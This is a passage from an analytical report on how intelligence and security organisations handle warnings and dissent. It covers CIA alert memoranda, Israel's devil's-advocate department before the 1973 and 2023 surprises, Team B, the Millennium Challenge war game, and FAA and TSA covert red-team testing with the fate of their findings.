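If those three crises were the only hits among the 23, the hit rate was 13%. That would be good enough for a leader who acts on a 5% chance, but useless to one who won't act below 50%. The true rate may well be higher, because Davies was giving examples, not a full tally. Colby admitted in his memoirs that some of the early memoranda were false alarms, but added that officials took some of the others seriously enough to prevent the predicted event. In a simple count, those would also appear as false alarms.

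The best contemporary evidence on how leaders used the alerts comes from a review in August 1975. Reviewers on the intelligence community's staff went through the memoranda one by one and interviewed their writers and recipients. They found that senior officials saw the alerts and noted the message. Nobody was seriously overusing the alerts, though officials may have underused them when Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, that May. The reviewers worked for Colby, who had invented the memorandum, which is a reason to discount their verdict a little. They also focused much more on whether leaders read the alerts than on whether anyone acted on them.

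In a separate interview, the staff of General Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the memoranda rarely told him anything new but were useful because they focused his attention on a particular trouble spot. His staff thought that about 15 a year was right, and that the memoranda would soon lose their effect if there were many more. This implies that every alert uses up some of a leader's attention, even if he doesn't act on it.

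Later warning reports seem to have ignored that advice. Davis (2003), who had worked for the CIA since 1956 as an analyst, manager and teacher, recalls a senior policymaker telling him he was indignant at what he saw as a bureaucratic need to warn in order to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. An office that must fill a list every week will find something to put on it, so its readers can no longer infer from a new warning that anything has changed.

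Nobody has extended the count of hits and misses to the later decades. Davis (2002) wrote that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful strategic warnings, which left people to learn mostly from the failures. His list of major surprises includes the revolution in Iran and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, both from the period of the warning officer or just before it.

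### Kuwait in 1990

The warning officer's post was 11 years old when Iraq massed its army on the Kuwaiti border in July 1990. Over the previous year, the CIA's regular analysts had repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term. According to Davis, they assumed that Iraq would need several years to recover from its long war with Iran. So many of them shared this assumption that they rarely examined it, and they did not tell readers how much their conclusion depended on it.

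Military warning analysts were more alarmed. The DIA and US Central Command, which was responsible for the region, raised their watch condition to "increased threat" on 21 July and to "significant threat" a few days later. On 1 August, the day before Iraq invaded Kuwait, they raised it to the highest level, "clear and immediate threat". No American command or agency had ever done that before a conflict began.

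Even the DIA's message was mixed. On 25 July it assessed that Iraq could occupy all of Kuwait in five days but was unlikely to use force. Readers who already doubted that Saddam Hussein would invade could take the second judgment as confirmation. The top-level alert was unambiguous, but it left about a day to act. Kuwait had partly stood down its forces on 26 July, when its leaders grew more confident in the oil negotiations.

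Charles Allen, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning at the time, later gave a first-hand account of those weeks to Mitzel, an Air Force officer, and explained why he thought others had missed the signs of Saddam's intentions until it was too late. Mitzel (1997) reports the account in *When Will We Listen?* and concludes that analysts and leaders dismissed Saddam's threats as rhetoric because they considered an invasion unthinkable. A warning officer in that position must overcome both the reader's own beliefs and a contrary estimate from the regional experts, who know the country better and have said the same thing for a year.

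Mitzel goes further and claims that Saddam's speeches alone should have made the invasion look nearly certain by 17 July. This is hard to accept because he read only a small sample of speeches, and with hindsight. In April 1990 Saddam had also threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, so an analyst who took every speech at face value would also have had to warn of a war with Israel.

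The CIA concluded from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that it needed to improve its ordinary analysis. Doug MacEachin, who ran its analytic directorate from 1993 to 1995, told analysts to state the assumptions a forecast depended on, say what might overturn them, and list the early signs that this was happening. Before the invasion, an analyst using this method would have written that the forecast of peace depended on Iraq being exhausted, and that armoured divisions moving south would count against it. The reform made the analyst who wrote the forecast responsible for warning, without requiring a separate office.

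In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons soon after electing a government that had promised to do so, and US intelligence again gave no warning. Two reviews found that analysts and their managers were still paying too little attention to testing assumptions. The CIA's inspector general blamed pressure to be fast, concise and decisive.

### Is every analyst a warning analyst?

Under the CIA's official doctrine, every analyst is a warning analyst, and sound analysis is the best guarantee of good warning. There is a practical case for this. Ten people cannot watch the whole world, as Colby's staff recognised when they kept the Strategic Warning Staff to a narrow mission. The analyst who covers a country knows the language and has the files and the contacts with policymakers. A central office warning about that country must either rely on the analyst's knowledge or do without it.

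Davis accepted the doctrine's intent but not its effect. When the agencies lost staff in the 1990s, they cut strategic warning more than support for day-to-day policy, and after September 2001 leaders moved still more analysts to immediate threats. He wanted ordinary units to do most of the warning, but he would have kept the warning officer to issue independent warnings and to give analysts a temporary place to work away from the pressures of their own units.

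John Gentry and Joseph Gordon defended warning specialists in their book *Strategic Warning Intelligence*. According to Proctor, they hold that successful warning analysts have unusual personal qualities and that few people are good at the job. Proctor objects that neither they nor Grabo, who held a similar view, has shown how these qualities differ from those of any good analyst.

He says most analysts try to identify the most probable outcome, while a warning analyst asks what else could happen. Suppose one of each puts the chance of an invasion at 10%. The first may report, accurately, that an invasion is unlikely. The second will report the 10% chance, which is the warning needed by a leader who would act on a chance as low as 5%.

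Proctor thinks that analysts could learn to work in both ways, although his evidence is indirect. He cites psychological research suggesting that people can change their habits of mind, but accepts that they find it hard to challenge a conclusion they have already reached. He is more confident that the offices where analysts work discourage warning. Customers keep asking for current intelligence and managers reward people for publishing it, so an analyst who is capable of warning may never get the time to do it. An office that has settled on an assessment also has reasons to defend it.

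Specialist offices provoke territorial disputes, and they often need powers to assign work to others and access to leaders that Proctor considers unrealistic. The Strategic Warning Staff, for example, was missing analysts. It was formally allowed to write directly to the president but had no power to make the Army send it one person.

The surprise in Kuwait happened while the warning officer was in post. In 2022, 11 years after the abolition, US agencies gave the warning about Ukraine that Ikani counts as a success. These cases count against the idea that a dedicated office is either necessary or sufficient. But two cases prove little about whether such an office helps, since the quality of the evidence and the enemy's secrecy also differed.

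The attacks of September 2001 show that neither model, nor any other way of organizing analysts, can ensure that officials act on a warning. A warning officer was in post at the time. In Davis's reading of the public record, the agencies warned that a major attack by al-Qaeda inside the United States was increasingly likely, and officials received the warning and believed it. But they did not take protective measures that matched the threat, such as stricter screening of air passengers, partly because of the cost and inconvenience.

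For this reason Davis wanted policymakers to share in the work from the start. They would help choose the threats to study and the indicators to watch, so that any warning would include some of their own thinking. His rough model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence officers write assessments together. The risk is that policymakers will steer the analysis towards what they already want to do, and Davis acknowledged that American officials had not always kept policymaking and analysis separate over Vietnam and Central America.

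Clarke and Eddy, whose proposal Proctor discusses, want a small White House team with a deliberately vague mandate to look across all departments for new threats. This would shorten the route to the president, but it is less clear how the team would follow a known threat over months or support decisions in a crisis. Proctor expects it to face most of the obstacles that the intelligence offices faced. He would start at a lower level, with teams that bring together intelligence officers and the people who must act, and with warning specialists who can sometimes assign work to other analysts.

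### What remains

The main survivor is the Defense Warning Network, which uses indicator lists and watch conditions. Proctor, its former senior analyst, says that most defence warning tracks threats already identified, such as an attack by a known enemy. That leaves a gap for dangers nobody has yet listed. The Defense Department has also lost some of its warning structure, because the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate no longer has an independent deputy for warning.

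Elsewhere in the community, the term "anticipatory intelligence" has largely replaced "strategic warning". According to Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, warning alerts a particular client to a fairly specific and imminent event, while anticipatory intelligence helps the agencies understand trends and where they may lead. The new term therefore drops Colby's requirement that a named person hear that he or she is being warned. As of spring 2026, Marchio was calling for a new review of the community's readiness to warn, including whether it needs a dedicated office.

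## Devil's-advocate units: Israel after 1973 and the rejected American proposal

A devil's advocate is a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing assessment. It tries to weaken a belief that leaders already hold, whereas a warning office adds another message to those they receive. The Catholic Church created the original post in the 16th century to argue against candidates for sainthood. Israel set up a permanent devil's-advocate unit after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973. American officials responded to the same war by debating a similar mechanism for 16 months, then dropped it.

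### The surprise of 1973 and the Agranat Commission

In the first days of October 1973, Egypt and Syria massed their armies along their front lines with Israel. Israeli military intelligence, Aman, could see much of the build-up. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in late September, and a day or two before the war the families of Soviet advisers began to leave Egypt and Syria. Aman's analysts took the Egyptian movements for an exercise and the Syrian ones for a precaution against an Israeli attack. They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called these assumptions "the concept".

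Aman still rated war improbable on 5 October. That night a source of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that the attack would come the next day. It began at about two in the afternoon, before most of Israel's reserves were in position.

The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The commission heard 58 witnesses in 140 sessions, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Its interim report in April 1974 recommended dismissing chief of staff David Elazar, Aman head Eli Zeira, and Zeira's deputy Aryeh Shalev, who ran the research department (listed in yom-kippur-1973.info's *The Agranat Commission*). The commission also complained that nobody had clearly defined who could order what in an emergency, including who could call up reserves when there was no time to convene the cabinet.

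Its main remedy for intelligence was competition. It wanted the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry to do their own research, so that Aman would no longer be the only body assessing the threat of war. *The Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), a Hebrew history of the unit that Aman set up after the war, traces three devices to the trauma of that war: competing research bodies, papers in which an analyst can record a different opinion, and the unit itself.

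### How the Israeli unit works

The unit, part of Aman, is officially called the Control Department, but Israelis usually call it Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more reasonable". The heads who appear in the history are colonels, one rank below the brigadier general who runs the research division they criticise and two below the major general who commands Aman. A recent head of Aman, Tamir Hayman, decided to make the department a civilian body, according to INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), a review of the book. The department is small, but it writes dozens of papers a year and can send them well beyond the research division.

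The book's first chapter, *What Is Intelligence Control?*, describes four ways of contesting an assessment. The book illustrates the devil's-advocate approach with a hypothetical assessment by the research division that Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer. The table's other rows extend that example.

| Approach | What the department writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | A complete case for the opposite conclusion, leaving out the contrary evidence | "Hamas intends to start a round of fighting this summer" |
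| Shadow | Its own sincere assessment of the same intelligence | An independent estimate, which may agree with the division's |
| Alternative thinking | A different account, built on questions that nobody has asked | How would Hamas react if its rivals were growing stronger? |
| Peer review | Comments on the strong, weak and unclear points of the argument | The estimate depends on a single kind of source |

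The writer of a formal counter-paper argues as a devil's advocate and need not believe the argument. The paper must begin by summarising the prevailing view, which is often the hardest part. Sternberg and colleagues give the example of an estimate that war has become more likely because of the risk of miscalculation. The analysts can claim to have been right whether or not war comes, so the writer has nothing definite to oppose. Sometimes the department has to reconstruct the prevailing view from meetings and presentations, or borrow a rival thesis from the press, academics or foreign diplomats.

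The department chooses what to contest largely by rationing its criticism. If it criticises one subject too often, readers stop trusting its objectivity. If it takes on too many subjects, each paper counts for less, and if it publishes too little, people forget it exists. It can publish without notice, which gets attention, but it may then lose access to the meetings where it learns what the researchers think. It can instead share drafts with them, but then it risks adopting their view.

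### The department's record before 2023

Three former officers of the department recount four episodes in *Control Through Four Stories* (Even, Kashi and Israel, 2023), another chapter of the book. They acknowledge that they are giving one side's testimony.

The best-known success was a paper that predicted less danger than the official estimate did. Israel's army had occupied a strip of southern Lebanon for years, and Aman believed that if the army left without Syria's agreement, the militant group Hezbollah would pursue it with attacks inside Israel. A March 1998 counter-paper predicted that attacks would instead fall significantly for at least the next few years, because Hezbollah and Syria would have achieved what they wanted and would not want to give Israel a reason to return. Aman's leaders debated the thesis properly and rejected it. In early 2000 the research division wrote a similar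 counter-paper of its own, which didn't change the official estimate either.

Israel withdrew from Lebanon in May 2000, and attacks along the border fell. Most of the attacks between then and the 2006 war were in one small disputed area. A reader in Prime Minister Ehud Barak's office had been more receptive to the papers. But Barak had already told the chief of staff that he would leave Lebanon by July 2000 with or without a Syrian deal, so the papers probably supported his decision more than they caused it.

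In April 2003 Shlomo Kashi, then head of the department, was teaching a course for naval intelligence officers. The class considered whether Hezbollah had weapons that could hit Israeli ships, and at first thought it did not. Kashi asked whether Iran had missiles that could do this, whether it would refuse to give them to Hezbollah, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. The answers suggested that Hezbollah probably had them. Kashi later searched the files and found several reports, some of which pointed to a long-range missile called the C-802.

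Kashi wrote to naval intelligence the next day and got no reply. He filed the question as unresolved and checked it every month, but didn't write to them about it again. On 14 July 2006 a C-802 hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* and killed four of the crew. It then emerged that naval intelligence had drafted a reply in July 2003 but never sent it. According to the draft, the reports were already known, and Iran had no reason to give such an advanced missile to a terrorist organisation. Sending the reply in 2003 would at least have exposed that assumption while there was time to argue about it.

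The department was wrong about Syria's secret nuclear reactor, judging in late 2006 that Syria's research with possible nuclear uses was still at an early stage. A major in Aman's technology section had suggested in January 2006 that Syria was building a reactor near Deir ez-Zor. He was so worried about looking ridiculous that he labelled his paper "outside the box" and presented it as a kind of devil's advocacy. His recommendation to search the area led imagery analysts to the right building that July, and Israel bombed it in September 2007.

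In the fourth episode, which concerns Egypt, the department wrote a counter-paper in August 2010, at the request of Aman's chief, against the view that President Hosni Mubarak would hand over power smoothly. The paper described suppressed public protest that might erupt around the time of his death. When the department presented it on 17 January 2011, the analysts asked the department's staff what they really expected. They agreed that an orderly succession was likely, but said the risk of mass unrest was higher than the official estimate allowed. The uprising began eight days later, while Mubarak was still alive.

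The department also argued in 2011 that Bashar al-Assad would survive the revolt in Syria, while the research division expected him to fall. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, with Russian and Iranian help. Israel, who wrote that part of the account, concedes that the department may have been right partly for the wrong reasons.

These cases were selected from the work of a department that writes dozens of papers a year, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate. Even, Kashi and Israel think a hit rate is the wrong measure. They point out that if the department were usually more accurate than the research division, Aman should replace the division with it. They would judge the department by whether it makes researchers more careful. This is a fair defence of a unit whose job is to look for exceptions, but a commander who receives a dissent still has to decide how much weight to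 give it, and knowing how often earlier dissents were right would help.

### Four warnings in September 2023

The head of the department challenged the prevailing view of Hamas four times in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023. He described this in a letter that December. Channel 12 obtained the letter, and The Times of Israel reported on it in *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

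He put the argument in writing on 21 and 26 September. By his account, both notes went to all decision-makers in the army and the political leadership. He also presented it at Aman's annual strategic assessment session on 26 September and repeated it the next day at a weekly debate before the head of Aman.

The official assessment was that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. He claimed that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because regional changes were working against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, showed signs of recovery. In the passages the article quotes, he gave no date or place for the confrontation and did not predict that thousands of people would break through the border fence and attack towns and army bases.

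The Times of Israel reports no answer from any recipient and no resulting change in Israel's defences. Ten days after the last warning, the army decided not to raise the readiness of the Gaza Division, despite the signs it received that night.

He was right about Hamas's intentions when the official view was wrong, but a warning of "confrontation" supports different precautions from a warning of invasion. Israel had fought several rounds with armed groups in Gaza since 2014, mostly with rockets and air strikes, and a reader would naturally have expected another. Suppose the notes persuaded a general that the chance of a confrontation within a month was 30%, up from 5%. If he thought that one confrontation in 50 would begin with a large ground invasion, his estimate of an invasion would rise only from 0.1% to 0.6%. A 30% chance of confrontation might justify preparing air defences. A 0.6%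 chance of invasion would justify moving troops only if this cost less than 0.6% of the loss it could avert. Given what happened, that may have been true, but it is a much harder case to make.

Israeli intelligence already had the information missing from the warning. More than a year earlier, it had obtained a Hamas plan for a ground invasion, which officials dismissed as an aspiration. Combining the plan with the department's argument about intentions would have produced a much more specific warning, though it still would not have included a date.

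### Why the challenge had so little effect

Understaffing may be part of the explanation. According to the book quoted by INSS, the department has a growing resource gap with the rest of the intelligence organisation, which makes it harder for the department to read the material and develop expertise. A larger staff might have found the invasion plan and built the case around it. But understaffing doesn't explain why readers did nothing with the argument that the head of the department made to them four times in a week.

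Readers may also have discounted it because disagreeing was his job. If a unit would write a counter-paper whether or not it had grounds for one, the paper's existence is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1), and readers can learn only from the arguments. In the Lebanon case, these were chains of reasoning that nobody could prove or disprove, and opponents used this against the department in debates. People also get used to warnings, as Even, Kashi and Israel observe. The officer in 2023 seems to have believed what he wrote, but a busy minister may not know which of the department's papers are sincere.

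Nobody had to act on the challenge, either. In 2008 Aman adopted a procedure under which a formal counter-paper requires a written reply from the research division and a debate chaired by the head of Aman or of the division. Kashi's letter about the missile predated this procedure, which covers only a handful of papers a year. The Egyptian paper of 2010 was one of them, but the division neither circulated a reply nor held the debate, although the department asked for a response.

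This last explanation has the most evidence, because the same thing happened in 2003 and 2010. But even if everyone had followed the procedure perfectly, it would have produced only an exchange between analysts. The division could have fully met its obligation by replying that Hamas was deterred and giving its reasons, and the commander of the troops around Gaza would not have had to decide anything.

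Other accounts place the problem outside the department. Heller's *The Road to the Intelligence Failure*, a retired colonel's study of Aman, describes decades in which the organisation grew stronger in technology and support for operations but weaker at strategic assessment. Few readers there may have been equipped to test an argument about Saudi diplomacy and the Palestinian Authority. The book adds that the department's influence has depended heavily on how far the head of Aman trusts its head. The department is meant to protect Aman from its leaders' errors, but it is therefore weakest under a leader who doesn't want to hear from it.

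### Colby's challenge mechanism

In Washington, William Colby wrote to Henry Kissinger on 27 October 1973 that the agencies' analysis had to include "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. According to Marchio's account of what followed, a covering memo that December predicted that everyone would want a challenge mechanism but would quarrel over the details.

Daniel Graham, then one of Colby's deputies, tried the idea at once. In January 1974 one of his staff played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham was most concerned about estimates that the agencies approved unanimously year after year. He suggested adding an annex to these estimates with an artificial dissent, clearly labelled as such.

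Colby's staff then spent most of 1974 on a study, for which they interviewed the current and former managers who would have to live with the mechanism. Most opposed a permanent one, for several reasons:

- Analysts should argue out their differences early, among themselves, before a draft hardens.
- Many papers have deadlines too tight for a formal challenge.
- People who play a role drift towards extreme positions, and everyone knows they are acting.
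- Policymakers would not know what to do with a counter-argument that the agencies themselves did not endorse.

George Carver, who supervised the National Intelligence Officers, added that majorities are sometimes wrong but not always, and that a permanent devil's advocate implied little confidence in the analysts. Some of these objections were partly territorial, since Carver's own officers would have been among those challenged. But the question about policymakers was a good one, and Israel's experience in 2023 suggests that it remains unanswered.

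The options ranged from an occasional outside critic to an office as large as Carver's. The study also found that the ones managers accepted most readily were generally the least likely to have a real impact. Richard Shryock, who led the reviews of intelligence failures, wanted the challenger to question the analysts instead of the policymakers. This person would not share the analysts' assumptions or read every daily report, and could point out what they had overlooked.

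Under the compromise that reached Colby in February 1975, Carver would have appointed a senior officer as devil's advocate for papers that were unusually important, plainly controversial or dangerous if wrong. If an error could do very serious damage, the advocate and the officer in charge of the paper would have reported in writing to Colby or the board of agency heads. Marchio found no record that Colby ever decided whether to adopt it.

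A year later, in the "Team B" exercise of 1976, the government had panels of outside experts reassess Soviet forces and aims in competition with the agencies' own analysts. Two panels, on missile accuracy and air defence, worked constructively. The third, on Soviet objectives, wrote a long polemic against the analysts, and someone soon leaked it. Its members believed what they wrote, so a challenge can be sincere without being useful.

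### Structured techniques as a substitute

The American agencies increasingly had analysts challenge their own judgements through structured analytic techniques. These are set procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible, such as the lists of assumptions that the CIA wanted from its analysts after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Marchio thinks the techniques spread partly because they let analysts question a judgement at a lower level and with less confrontation. A 2007 directive told analysts to use them where possible. Devil's advocacy survived as one technique among many. The agencies also created a few small dissenting posts after the September 2001 attacks, including the CIA's Red Cell and a devil's advocate at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

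The substitution avoided the problem of an unwelcome outsider by having analysts examine their own work, but those who share an assumption may leave it off the list. Sternberg and colleagues consider this the main argument for a separate unit, because people protect their own ideas and cannot be relied on to find their own blind spots.

The techniques have had few tests, and the results are not very encouraging. In the best-known technique, analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with every explanation and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave a probability problem to analysts trained in the method and to untrained colleagues. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities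 were slightly less accurate. Averaging several analysts' estimates, after correcting each for inconsistencies, helped much more. The study tested one technique on one artificial task, so it is weak evidence about the others.

### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

Experiments on devil's advocacy give it moderate support. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had small groups of business students work on a company's problem. Groups with a built-in critic made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and with each other. Schwenk's meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), found that people made better decisions when an expert's recommendation came with a critique than when it came alone.

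Sincere dissent seems to work better still. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with people assigned to disagree. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better thinking in the rest of the group, even when the group knew that the assigned advocate actually held the assigned view. This suggests the assignment itself weakens the effect, perhaps because listeners feel less need to reconsider when someone argues under instruction.

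If that carries over to intelligence staffs, the officer who warned in September 2023 was at a disadvantage, because his title led readers to expect dissent, even though his seems to have been sincere. But the participants in these experiments met briefly and had no careers or past estimates to defend. They didn't hear from the same critic every month for years, so the experiments can't show how quickly people get used to one. The experiments also measured the quality of thinking or of a recommendation, not whether it led to action such as moving troops.

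The assigned role of devil's advocate may also do some good that the experiments miss, by helping people in an intelligence organisation voice dissent in the first place. The major who suspected a Syrian reactor sincerely thought it possible, but he presented his view as devil's advocacy because he was afraid to express it otherwise.

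## Red teams and what happens to their findings

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, system or assessment as an adversary would, so it can report what happened as well as what might happen. A general can disagree with a devil's advocate who says a base is badly defended. After a red team has broken into the base, the general may still object that the attack was unrealistic, but that is a narrower dispute than whether the base is safe.

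### From commission to decision

A red-team exercise has six steps, and problems at any of them can weaken the result. First, a sponsor commissions the exercise and usually controls the report too. Second, the sponsor sets the scope, meaning the targets, the permitted methods and how much notice the defenders get. The third step is to secure the team's independence, which depends on who picks the members, who pays them, and whether they will later need jobs from the people they embarrass.

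The team then attacks and records what worked. Its report has to reach the people who can fix the weakness, and someone with authority has to decide whether to fix it, accept the risk or reject the finding. This decision is easy to omit because the attackers and the report's writers have finished their work by then.

Organisations now use red teams on computer networks, military plans and AI models. The cases below differ most in the final step.

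### Team B and the choice of members

People often call the Team B exercise of 1976 a red team, although it attacked an intelligence estimate and produced only an argument. Its sponsor was the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that already believed the agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. William Colby held off the board's first request in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to the exercise the next year. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*, a history of how the estimates were made, reports that President Gerald Ford by then faced a challenge from hard-liners in his own party.

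The board helped select the members, who included Richard Pipes, Paul Nitze and Daniel Graham, all known critics of arms control talks with Moscow. Their December 1976 report claimed that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first.

*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome of the panel on Soviet objectives. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents. The committee thought outside review was legitimate, and it did not judge whose estimates were right.

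On the whole, the panel on objectives seems to have overstated the Soviet threat. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as they had by then. It also suggested that the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines might mean that one had already been deployed. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that even a theoretical ability to destroy American missiles would probably have brought Moscow no political gain, because the outcome of an attack was so uncertain and the remaining American forces were so strong.

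The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the panel, crediting it with exposing bad habits in the CIA's work, such as assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. That criticism could be sound even if the panel's forecasts were poor. But the conclusion of a panel chosen for its views, like a devil's advocate's dissent, adds little to the evidence cited for it.

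No one had to accept or answer the panel's findings one by one. A newspaper claimed that the exercise had reversed the official estimate, but the Senate committee said this was wrong. Pulcini finds that the agencies seriously considered some of the panel's methods, while the Senate's criticism prevented a repeat of the exercise. President Jimmy Carter abolished the advisory board.

### Two teams inside the organisation they challenged

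In the summer of 2002 the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million and combined live forces with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats. In the simulation he sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

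The controllers refloated the fleet and continued. They later told Van Riper's side to leave some of its air defences exposed and not to attack certain landings. He gave up his command in protest. The controllers had a practical reason for restarting, since thousands of real troops were available for only a few weeks and had come to practise other operations. Van Riper's stronger complaint was that commanders would cite the constrained game as proof that their new concepts worked. In a later report, the military conceded that the controllers had restricted his side until the ending was scripted.

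In this case, the sponsor also owned the concepts being tested and could change the rules during play. Stopping the exercise to record the defeat, then running the landings as a separate training event, would have met the needs of both the test and the training.

The CIA's Red Cell has a different weakness, which is that readers can find its papers stimulating and do nothing. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, created the cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked a few analysts to write provocative papers outside the normal review process. Some imagine an adversary's plans, but others are closer to devil's advocacy. One paper, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, was about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The cell's survival suggests that directors have valued it, but there is no public count of the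 decisions it changed, so outsiders can't judge its effect with confidence.

### The aviation red team before September 2001

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a team of four to eight agents who tried to smuggle simulated bombs and weapons past airport security. The team produced hard evidence about airport screening for years. Airlines were then responsible for screening and hired contractors to do it.

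In Frankfurt in 1996, the team planned 60 tests of how well American carriers X-rayed checked bags. The screeners missed the first 13 simulated bombs. The team paused for a few months to let the airlines improve, then tried 18 more, and the screeners missed those too. If the screeners had caught one bomb in ten on average, the chance of 31 misses in a row would have been about 4%.

Security did poorly in the team's tests throughout the team's existence, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), which investigated after a former member, Bogdan Dzakovic, alleged a cover-up. The investigators found no deliberate suppression, but they did find that headquarters didn't track whether anyone had fixed the weaknesses. Headquarters sent letters of correction to airlines but usually gave no copies to the field offices that supervised those airlines. The team's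 charter generally didn't include going back to check.

The FAA's lawyers and managers also faced a fairness problem. Field offices ran their own tests and could seek fines when an airline failed, but only under standard criteria that the screening companies knew in advance. Inspectors had to put the simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag and position it to show clearly on the X-ray. The red team hid its simulated bombs among other objects, as a terrorist might. Because this went beyond the criteria, the FAA held that it could not use the team's findings to penalise anyone.

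The agency therefore had an easy test with legal consequences and a realistic test without them.

Some findings did lead to action. In Frankfurt, FAA staff used X-ray images of the missed bags to train screeners, and German officials agreed to add further layers of security. The inspector general's office later told the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures, that managers had expected the bad results and wanted to use them to persuade Congress to pay for better explosives detectors. Unlike most of the team's other reports, these findings were relevant to a pending funding decision.

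The Special Counsel said that the programme was grossly mismanaged and that this had seriously compromised aviation security. Acting on the findings might not have stopped the September 2001 hijackings, because the hijackers probably carried small knives that the rules allowed at the time, and the team's most damning results concerned bombs.

### Airport screening since 2001

Congress gave airport screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also took over covert testing. In February 2003 its head, James Loy, promised a system to track recommendations and follow up with officials who didn't reply. He also barred every former red-team member from the new testing programme and presented this as accountability. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel rejected that claim because investigators had faulted the managers, not the testers.

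In June 2015 the press revealed that undercover auditors from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts (96%). The secretary of homeland security immediately removed the TSA's acting head and ordered retraining, but this response depended on the secretary's choice and on the publicity. Finding the weaknesses wasn't the main obstacle. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that after one such round of failures, Inspector General John Roth told Congress that the results had surprised nobody, because the TSA's own tests showed much the same.

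Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* reported that another round of tests still found weaknesses in both equipment and staff, more than two years after the auditors found extremely high failure rates with body scanners. Press accounts put the new failure rate at around 80%. That may have been an improvement, but the auditors classified the details, and the two rounds may not have been equally hard.

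The TSA had also created a formal process in 2015 for fixing weaknesses. Its inspectors submitted nine that they had found through covert tests, but by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Officials sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office should start work. The process had no deadlines for its main steps, and the TSA agreed to add them.

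A deadline was not enough in the next dispute. In July 2025 the department let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. Auditors tested the change and concluded that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively. In August the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, sent the secretary, Kristi Noem, a type of urgent letter that his office rarely uses.

The department then restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Federal law and department policy gave officials 90 days to say whether they agreed with the final report of November 2025 and what they would do about it. By late March 2026, Cuffari had received no answer. Noem had testified that her department had carried out all the recommendations, but Cuffari said he had seen no evidence of it. A senator said Congress's auditors had been unable to get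 the report for their own review, according to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*.

Senator Tammy Duckworth argued in April that the department's silence broke federal law, and she demanded an end to the policy (her letter is in WTOP News, *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy*, 2026). In November 2026 Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, was still defending the policy and told a House hearing that it had never put travellers at risk (Price, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*, 2026). Outsiders can't check his claim while the findings remain secret. Missing the deadline did not suspend the policy or transfer the decision to anyone else, so the department could keep the policy without answering the auditors.

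### Tests with legal effect

American nuclear plants face a stricter rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must stage a mock assault on each covered plant at least once every three years. Attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to reach and "destroy" a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core or spent fuel. Their numbers, weapons and skills are limited to those in the design basis threat, an official description of the attack a plant must be able to defeat.

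A law Congress passed in 2005 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure that a nuclear plant's owner corrects any material defect in the guard force that a mock attack exposes. In practice, inspectors expect temporary protection to be in place before they leave. The commission licenses the owner and can also order changes or a shutdown.

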